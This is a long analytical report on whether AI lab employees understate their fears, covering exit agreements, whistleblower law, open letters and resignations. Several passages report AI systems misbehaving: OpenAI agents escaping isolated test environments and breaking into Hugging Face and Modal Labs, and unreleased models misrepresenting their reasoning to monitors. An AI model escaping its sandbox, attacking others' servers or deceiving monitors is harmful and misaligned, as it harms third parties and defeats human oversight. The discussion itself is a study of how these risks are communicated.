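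Neither kind of reform would have helped Rajan much. He held one of the most senior posts at the IMF and warned the people who ran the world's central banks in specific terms, but nobody had a duty to answer him. A rule that somebody must reply in writing to a serious warning, and say what evidence would change their mind, would create that duty, though it could not guarantee a good reply.

The remedies can also interfere with one another. The evaluators wanted the IMF to "err more often in the direction of emphasizing risks," which makes sense if the staff were too timid. But officials had complained about an unranked list of dangers, and timid staff told to emphasize risks may make the list longer. That would protect the staff, because every danger would be on record, but governments would be no better informed.

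A wrong diagnosis can also give false comfort. Suppose legislators decide that AI researchers are muting their fears, and pass a law protecting anyone who speaks out. If few come forward, the legislators may conclude that there was little to fear, even though the researchers might share a blind spot, as the IMF's economists did, or might have been voicing their fears for years to people who weren't listening.

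### The muted warnings that nobody remembers

All of these cases come from disasters. Nobody commissions an inquiry when experts mention a danger only gently and it comes to nothing, so a history of muted warnings will consist almost entirely of ones that should have been louder.

Studying only the warnings that came before disasters can be misleading. Suppose that on 100 occasions experts privately see a 10 percent chance of disaster, and they are right about the odds. Each time they mute their warning and nobody acts, so about 10 disasters follow. Investigators who study those 10 find a muted warning every time. Muting a warning then seems to lead to disaster, although about 90 of the 100 muted warnings were not followed by one.

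On the other 100 occasions the experts are blunt, and governments take precautions that prevent half of the disasters. Five still happen. Of the 95 occasions without a disaster, the precautions prevented one on only five, and none was coming on the other 90. Bluntness therefore prevents five disasters but requires 100 rounds of precautions, so it is worthwhile only if a disaster costs more than 20 times as much as a round of precautions. That may well be true of pandemics, but nobody could learn it from the 10 inquiries, which contain no information about the cost of false alarms or how often blunt warnings work.

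A prevented disaster is also hard to tell from a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing software that might have failed when the date changed to 2000. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason. Other warnings are easier to judge, such as those behind the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Even people known for correct warnings look different when judged over a longer period. In December 1996 Shiller told the Fed's governors that stocks were overpriced. Prices roughly doubled over the next three years and then crashed, so an inquiry might have found him reckless in 1999 but asked in 2002 why nobody had listened. Michael Lewis recounts in *The Premonition* that Mecher, then working in the White House, wanted to close schools during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. President Obama decided against it,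 and the virus turned out to be mild. Mecher's emails from 2020 make him seem clear-sighted, and perhaps he was, but a fair test of his judgment would count both outbreaks.

To find out how often muting a warning is a mistake, researchers would need a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. For pandemics, they could take every outbreak of a new or unusual disease the World Health Organization reported over 20 years. For each, they would need to know how likely experts privately thought a disaster was, what they told outsiders, what the outsiders did, and what followed. They could then compare gentle and blunt warnings about dangers the experts had rated as equally likely. Otherwise blunt warnings would look wiser than they are, because people tend to be blunter when the evidence is stronger.

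The private estimates would be the hardest to get. The Times published the Red Dawn emails because the pandemic had made them interesting, and journalists asked for Fauci's for the same reason. Few people request doctors' emails about an outbreak that never spread widely, and many of those emails no longer exist. A usable comparison group would probably have to start with estimates that experts write down and date before anyone knows the outcome.

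## What AI employees may say, and how it reaches the public and governments

AI researchers often need their employer's permission to talk to a journalist, whereas Shiller could publish a book about a housing bubble without asking the New York Fed. Until May 2024, researchers who left OpenAI and then criticized it could also lose shares worth millions of dollars.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

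That month the news site Vox revealed the contract that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It included a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for life. Signers could not admit that the agreement existed, according to a Vox passage that Willison (2024) reproduces. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

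In *OpenAI Fallout*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reviews the documents Vox published. OpenAI gave people as little as seven days to sign, although their original contract had allowed 60. It extended the deadline when they objected. When some pushed back on the threat to cancel their shares, the company threatened instead to exclude them from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which OpenAI lets people turn their shares into cash. Without such sales, shares in a private company are worth little in practice.

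Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Business Insider reported that Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023 that bore his signature. Mowshowitz notes that these documents gave the company unusual powers to take shares back. The signature doesn't prove that Altman knew about the provision, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

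On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released people who had already signed it, unless the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Mowshowitz doubted that this was legally binding, and pointed out that OpenAI could still decide who took part in tender offers.

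It is hard to say how many people the agreement silenced. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee who signed it recalls assuming that the company couldn't mean to sue anyone for a true and reasonable remark. This person had never considered that OpenAI could take the shares back. Others may have read the same terms and said nothing critical for years.

The clause that kept the ban on criticism secret probably misled outsiders more than the ban itself did. If everyone had known that former employees could not criticize OpenAI, nobody would have taken their silence as a good sign. Mowshowitz relays a proposal that people in the field post a dated statement that they are under no secret agreement, and take it down if they ever sign one. Its removal would suggest to readers that the person had signed, without the person having to say so.

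Anthropic had a similar dispute a few weeks later. Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, wrote that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and had started removing them in June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that their agreement had explicitly barred them from discussing it. McCandlish then wrote that the company was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential agreement of this kind.

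Much less money was at stake at Anthropic. Companies mostly offer severance to people they dismiss, so someone who refused to sign probably gave up weeks or months of extra pay, whereas an OpenAI employee might have lost most of what they had earned. But the secrecy would have misled outsiders in the same way.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to speak. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four promises:

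- Not to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- To set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with expertise.
- To let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

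The last of these is the most demanding for a company, because it would have to tolerate a leak. Saunders, one of the signers, helps clarify what a company would give up under the others. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he distinguishes an argument that a system could cause harm from technical information that would help a competitor copy the system. Ruth's 20 percent is an opinion about harm that a rival lab could not use.

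Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

### Permission to talk to the media

In 2025, Nanda gave an unusually candid account of how large companies in general decide which employees may talk to the media, though some of it was his best guess. He wrote that employees may speak on the record only as long as the company trusts them not to say anything a reporter could turn into a hostile headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and the podcaster usually doesn't want to annoy the lab because they hope to interview other people who work there.

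Nanda did not think a company would fire someone for a single alarming remark. He thought it would more likely stop approving that person's interviews, and that someone who then kept going on prominent podcasts against instructions might lose their job. He considered an alarming social media post much less risky than an unapproved interview.

Nanda thought that these rules still let employees at his lab say a fair amount about the dangers being real, and that jargon helped. A researcher can talk about "self-exfiltration" instead of saying that an AI might escape the data center. Specialists will understand the term, and most reporters will not build a headline on it. Nanda tries to say only true things and avoids subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He was sorry that viewers of a recent interview with him might draw wrong conclusions from it. He thought listeners should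 assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind.

That is sound advice, but a listener can't use it to infer what the speaker left out. Someone who assumes that every interviewee is a little more alarmed than they sound will judge Ruth more accurately, but will misjudge a colleague of hers who really is calm.

Conditions also seem to differ between companies. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion wrote that people there can express blunt views with little social penalty, but did not expect this to be true elsewhere. A former OpenAI researcher remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, but in hindsight often could not name anything specific that had been worth fearing. This fear resembles the unexamined rules that Detert and Edmondson found among employees of other companies.

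### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety committees denying that they had mishandled anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

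OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.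 He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but told it something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could also have enforced a clear policy more strictly against people it found troublesome. Outsiders can't tell whether either happened, because OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared. It may have a good reason, since describing the information could reveal it.

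Either way, colleagues may conclude that OpenAI punishes critics, as Morrison and Milliken's theory would predict. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week before. If that is accurate, OpenAI's staff had been fairly free to speak until then.

An earlier case was equally hard to judge. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

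### Who joins and who leaves

Rules about speech affect only the people who work at a lab, who are not a random sample of those who understand AI. As Nanda wrote, anyone who considers a ban the most important goal has no strong reason to work at a lab. But some people take a job there because they are worried and hope to make the company safer from the inside, so hiring does not select only for people who are calm about AI.

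People who become more worried after joining may resign, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 100 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 30 percent and the other 80 put it at 5 percent, so the average is 10 percent. If half of the worried group resigns, the average among those who stay falls to about 7.8 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. An anonymous survey of the remaining staff would give the lower figure even if everyone answered honestly.

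The ten who left can now speak more freely, but they no longer see the newest models.

### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no general federal law protecting people who report dangers at private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the law protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees, and that private-sector protections are mostly limited to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body beforehand. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

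California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, fills part of this gap. The state already protected employees who reported violations of the law. SB 53 also protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that such a risk must involve a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The AI must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York protects people who report a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

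SB 53 does not protect contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is little for one with more than $500 million in revenue. The threat of a lawsuit may deter companies more, since an employee can win damages and the law shifts the burden of proof toward the company. Large labs must also run an anonymous internal channel for concerns, report to the board on it every quarter, and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

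SB 53 also limits softening by forbidding large labs to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Employees may report violations to the authorities. However, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis. An executive who reasonably but mistakenly thinks a model is safe can therefore say so.

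A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people, including contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it. Those covered could report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with twice the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the whistleblower proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress could also weaken existing protections. A bipartisan draft from the same month would override state laws on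 AI for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), though how much of SB 53 would survive depends on the final wording.

In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have been legally protected against retaliation since August 2, 2026. Before then, they relied mainly on confidentiality, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report through a secure website to the EU's AI Office, which on the same date gained powers to investigate companies that make general-purpose models and to enforce the rules on them. Contractors and suppliers can also use the website, but protection against retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law, according to the whistleblower group AIWI. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract would therefore probably not be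 protected.

European law mostly protects people who report a breach of the law. The EU has postponed many obligations for "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until those obligations apply, a company that ignores them is not in breach, so an employee who reports it may not be protected.

Suppose Ruth's lab lets a new model do most of the research on its successor, with two people checking its work. She thinks this is reckless, but no law forbids it. SB 53 would protect her for reporting it only if she were one of the employees responsible for managing such risks and had reasonable cause to believe that the arrangement poses a specific danger of a catastrophe. She might have reasonable cause if she had seen the model evade its monitors, but might not if she only had a strong sense that two people were too few.

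Her 20 percent estimate is even harder to fit into these laws, which mainly protect people with evidence of something happening now. It is a belief about the future, covering the whole industry over almost two decades, and she can't point to a specific incident, model or failure by her employer.

These laws also protect only reports made to certain people or authorities. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The federal bill adds members of Congress. Neither covers statements on a podcast, so if Ruth's employer fired her for giving the number there, she would need some other legal ground to challenge the firing. EU law protects some people who go public, but usually only if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

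Without these limits, any employee who disliked a company's strategy could claim to be a whistleblower, and the company could hardly dismiss anyone who campaigned against it. But the limits also mean that the law protects Ruth best when she takes documents about a particular danger to an official, and does little for an employee who just wants to tell the public how worried she is.

### How information gets out

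#### Company safety reports

SB 53 requires large labs to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to summarize their assessments of those risks before they release a new model. Employees write these reports, and in a large company managers and lawyers will normally review them. Once the model is public, outsiders can test some of the claims, such as whether it refuses to help with a dangerous task. They cannot test models that the company uses only internally. The company sends summaries of its risk assessments for those models to a state office, which keeps them confidential.

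Companies may also remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the final version of the law dropped all mention of outside audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Labs must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public will get only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

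Even an accurate report may not show how worried each author is, because they all sign the same text.

#### Testimony and lobbying

A company can prepare its chief executive's opening statement to Congress, but it can't control the questions. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman's answer was about jobs. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, and Marcus doubted that it was unemployment. Altman then said he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world. Testimony like this is one of the easier kinds of statement to check, because anyone can look it up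 and compare it with what the witness wrote elsewhere. But "significant harm" is about as vague as "serious risks," and Altman gave the senators no numerical estimate of the risk.

Lobbying leaves less of a public record. The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, so outsiders can check which side a company took, but not what its representatives told lawmakers in meetings. Early drafts of the bill protected contractors, but the final law did not. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the lawmaker who sponsored it said at a later event that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes. Someone may have had a good argument for leaving contractors out, but the public can't evaluate it.

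#### Private briefings

In a private conversation, only the insider herself edits what she says. She can mention unpublished results and answer follow-up questions without worrying about headlines. In principle, this makes a briefing the best way to convey a number like Ruth's. But Ruth did not use her briefing that way, and according to Soares, neither did the guests at his dinner.

Briefings are also nearly impossible to check. Some officials could not remember warnings that IMF staff had given them in private, and a legislator's aide may leave with only a page of notes. Regulators can do better if they keep records and ask for evidence. The EU's AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office may learn a good deal from these dialogues, but what it learns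 will not necessarily reach the public.

#### Outside evaluators

The main reason to have an evaluator such as METR is that it can contradict the company, so readers of its reports don't have to take the company's word for everything. In late August 2026, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, METR published a detailed report on it.

But the lab usually decides what an evaluator may see, and the evaluator needs access again next year. SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation, LawAI notes, so a lab that disliked a report could decline to invite them back. Evaluators also learn a great deal from talking with the lab's employees, some of whom may be more careful about those conversations after October 2026. The former OpenAI employee who misread the exit agreement had sold all their shares in the company to avoid a conflict with METR's work. Outsiders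 can check whether an evaluator has a financial interest of this kind, but it is much harder to check which tests the evaluator wanted to run and couldn't.

#### Open letters

Everyone who signs a joint letter must accept every sentence, so the text tends toward what the most cautious signer will accept. The letter from Hilton and colleagues listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50 percent could sign it, and so could someone who thought extinction very unlikely and cared mostly about misinformation. Economists call it pooling when people with different beliefs make the same statement, so that listeners can't tell them apart.

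Signers' names and employers are easy to verify, and readers can count them. Anonymous signatures protect people who would otherwise stay silent, but outsiders can't tell whether an anonymous signer at OpenAI runs a research team or joined last month.

#### Resignations and leaks

Someone who resigns can write their own statement, within the limits of their contract. If they give up a high salary over safety, the public has some reason to think they are sincere. They may still be wrong, and the colleagues who stayed may disagree with them. A resignation letter may also leave out the technical evidence behind it, since former employees usually remain bound by confidentiality.

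When employees leak information, a journalist decides what to publish. Leaked documents are the most useful because outsiders can check a company's claims against them. Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity, and within days readers could see his signature on leaked documents. Anonymous remarks are weaker evidence. When more than two dozen sources told Axios about fears at Anthropic and OpenAI, readers learned that the worry extended beyond one or two people. But they could not tell how the reporter had found the sources, or how many calm employees she could have found with the same effort. Company reports err toward calm, but leaks may err toward alarm because reporters have more use for dramatic quotations than dull ones.

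### What officials believe

Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials about AI in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A majority supported federal oversight of AI, and Republicans became more favorable to it between the two surveys. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These answers are three years old, and lab executives don't usually brief city and county officials.

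Security officials can also misread warnings. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested how nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries judge probabilities. Statements they considered 90 percent likely to be true were true less than 60 percent of the time. The test did not measure their beliefs about AI, but officials this sure of their own judgment may not notice that a warning of "serious risks" gives no probability and that they have supplied one themselves.

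McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September 2026 members of Congress were expressing more willingness to regulate AI. They made these public statements under pressure, and what they said may differ from what they believed.

To find out what officials think privately, people often rely on someone who has met them. Suppose a campaigner returns from a dozen meetings in Washington and reports that Congress is secretly terrified of AI. Her report is some evidence, since she was in the meetings. But the offices that agreed to see her were probably friendlier than most. Politicians are good at making visitors feel that they agree, and she may remember signs of interest better than signs of boredom. She also has an incentive to say that Congress is worried, because it makes her seem well connected, and her donors and allies will work harder if they think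 they are winning. Finally, she may be generalizing from a few members to all 535.

If she had reported that Congress was hostile, listeners should have been cautious too, though perhaps a little less. She might have wanted to alarm her supporters or excuse a lack of progress. But people seem more tempted to claim that the powerful agree with them than to claim the opposite, especially when nobody can check.

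The same caution applies to a remark Soares made in his 2025 exchange with Nanda. He wrote that several elected officials had told him they noticed lab employees never asked for the race to stop, and wondered how serious the danger could be. This is plausible, and Soares was in a position to hear it, but the remark also supported his argument that lab employees should speak out. It would be stronger evidence if the officials had said this to a pollster with no view on the matter.

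Reports about what an AI company "really thinks" have these problems too. Nanda described large companies as collections of groups that may disagree or barely communicate. The communications staff who refuse an interview may know little about the company's safety research, and the chief executive may never hear about the refusal. If Ruth's employer cuts her "20 percent" from a podcast, its leaders may want to hide the danger, or someone in the press office may just have had a rule about numbers.

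## Do AI insiders say less than they believe?

Some critics of AI companies think insiders understate the danger to protect their jobs, their firms and their influence. Others think insiders overstate it, because a frightening technology attracts investors and because companies that warn of danger may get to help write the rules.

If insiders understate the danger, they should sound more worried in private than in public, as Ruth did, and become blunter once they leave and have less to lose. If they overstate it, they should sound calmer in private, and those who leave should mostly drop the subject, since they no longer gain from raising it. If they are sincere, they should sound about the same in private, in public and after they leave.

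Public statements by former employees are hard to interpret. A former employee may still own shares in the company, or may have joined a nonprofit whose donors like alarming news. These statements may also overrepresent alarm, since many people leave because they are alarmed, while someone who leaves for a better salary has no reason to post about extinction. A single company might both exaggerate and play down risks, telling investors that its models will transform the economy and telling legislators that the models are under control.

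### Anonymous interviews from 2025

The interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger are useful because they predate the alarm of 2026 by a year. Of the 25 researchers, seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Most of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the gravest risks. In 18 interviews, people worried that it would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

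Seven lab researchers who were promised anonymity all took the idea of AI improving itself seriously and said they regularly discussed it at work. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised such worries unprompted. If the researchers had been exaggerating in public, we would expect them to have sounded less concerned when anonymous.

Some of the academics, who were more skeptical as a group, described pressure not to sound alarmed. One PhD student said that anyone who brought up these scenarios at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot." A lab researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. So in 2025 it may have been harder to voice this worry at a university than at a company building the technology. Skeptics thought the divide arose because labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.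 Lab researchers also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the labs.

The study's sample and analysis limit what we can conclude. Only 14 percent of the people invited agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations, and seven were invited because they had published on subjects such as AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions. People who had thought a lot about self-improving AI were therefore probably overrepresented, although Field and colleagues did look for people who disagreed with one another. One author alone grouped the answers into themes, and an AI model sorted people's positions for the charts.

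The results also can't show whether anyone softened a belief. The participants are anonymous, so nobody can compare what one of them told the interviewer with what that person said on a podcast. And someone can call a risk severe and urgent and still think it has a 2 percent chance of happening.

### Milder forecasts about jobs

As OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, their chief executives began to sound less worried about unemployment. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had warned of a white-collar bloodbath, now said cheaper AI could create new demand for workers. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he and his team had been right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effect on office jobs. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* notes that the change came as consumers were turning against AI and both companies were about to need ordinary investors'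 goodwill.

Some of their employees had sounded gloomier. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* relays a February 2026 report that Anthropic staff were privately worried about what their product would do to the labor market. One felt they were coming to work "to put myself out of a job," though an employee could expect that without expecting mass unemployment.

The executives might be softening a forecast they still believe. They might also have changed their minds, which would be reasonable given that American unemployment was holding steady at 4.1 percent in September 2026. Or they might have exaggerated the earlier forecast, and the milder statements would be closer to what they had believed all along. A prediction that AI will replace office workers is also a claim about how much employers will pay for AI, and Steve Dowling, a podcast host who discusses corporate communications, told Axios that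 such talk is "part fundraising." We would need the companies' internal job forecasts to choose among these explanations.

### A letter that the employers approved

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement with 1,171 signatories. The signatories warned that once AI could do AI research, it might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that research.

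The AI workers who signed the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls its wording careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

For most employees, signing took little courage. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even someone with a very high threshold for speaking could sign a letter that the boss had already endorsed. We therefore can't infer from the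 1,171 names how many people would have spoken against their employer's wishes or, because of pooling, how worried the signers were.

The comments that 76 of the signers added are more revealing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive, which goes well beyond the letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. His comment suggests that many people were already worried but couldn't count on others to admit it. Matthew Rahtz of Google signed because the recent pace of progress had been "a shock," even after he had spent three years evaluating AI systems.

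Only about 6 percent of the signers commented, and they were probably among the more worried. Still, at least some employees believed something much stronger than the text they signed, and said so under their own names.

### Coxon and the colleagues who answered him

In his resignation post in early September, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade." SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports that he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he was helping to make models more capable and was not on a safety team.

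Three of Coxon's former colleagues, all safety researchers at Anthropic, backed him publicly within about two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (making AI systems behave as people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that AI could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

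Hubinger's claim was weaker than Coxon's in one way, because a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. He also said that the models of the time posed little risk, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about later systems that could help build ever more capable successors. Someone who heard only "AI could kill all humans" might have thought he meant the chatbots people were already using.

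It is also unclear whom he meant by "we." The three men were presumably describing conversations they had had, and people who work on AI safety probably talk mostly to each other. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) found that many AI researchers, though not all, shared some version of Coxon's concerns. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) quotes Coxon's complaint that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." If Coxon is right about them, many people building AI sound fairly calm because that is how they feel.

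Coxon does not seem to be exaggerating for money. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused that company of gambling with people's lives too, which was unlikely to raise their value. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, a point he would probably have left out if he had wanted only to cause alarm.

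His case is weaker evidence that insiders become blunter after leaving, because we don't know how he described the danger to outsiders while he was employed.

### What anonymous sources added in November

In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios about fears over unreleased models. They said some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

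On the general danger, the anonymous remarks were not much more alarming than the signed ones, which suggests that insiders were no longer hiding most of their fear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. Hubinger's public estimate was as frightening as anything in the Axios report.

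The anonymous sources were more forthcoming about their employers. They called executives out of touch and feared that those executives would put profits ahead of safety. They also described unreleased models, including some that misrepresented their reasoning to human monitors. An employee who said either kind of thing under her own name could lose her job, especially after OpenAI's dismissals in October. So by November, insiders seem to have been holding back criticism of their bosses and details of secret models more than their opinion of how dangerous AI is.

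An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The complaint that executives were out of touch seems to conflict with Marks's claim, which Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers, or only of Anthropic. Employees could also mistake a worried executive for a complacent one. For example, an executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent might keep building because she thinks stopping would let a more reckless company take the lead. An employee who sees her keep building may conclude that she isn't worried.

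### Hidden beliefs or new evidence

In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Mowshowitz argues that people had already begun admitting they thought AI might well kill everyone, and that Coxon "turned that cascade into an avalanche." Insiders may instead have become more worried, because there was a good deal to worry about in 2026.

In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June, it disclosed that AI was writing more than 80 percent of its code. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." By September, investigators had found that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had escaped environments meant to isolate them over several months.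 About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and at most six considered telling a human.

These findings surprised people who had been warning about AI for years. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR he would have expected the agents to be "more selfish" and to inform on one another. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the outside investigation for METR, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Both had already been open about the risk, so their reactions are good evidence that the summer changed some informed people's minds, rather than prompting them to reveal beliefs they had hidden.

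This explanation fits the July letter less well. The letter came out only a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and a text acceptable to people at several rival companies probably took longer than that to prepare. Anthropic had already made the letter's main point in June, that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. The fear of AI outrunning human control had also come up in 17 of the 25 interviews almost a year earlier. The worry therefore existed before the breach, though the breach may have persuaded more people to sign.

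Hubinger, Marks and Benton were responding to Coxon in September, so this was a cascade in which one person's decision to speak clearly prompted others to do so. This doesn't mean they had been hiding anything. Around the end of 2025, AISTR's *Newsletter 20* recommended an article in which Hubinger argued that alignment was still a hard, unsolved problem. Anthropic had said in March 2023 that nobody knew how to make powerful AI systems reliably safe, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Outsiders who had missed these statements could easily mistake the September posts for a confession.

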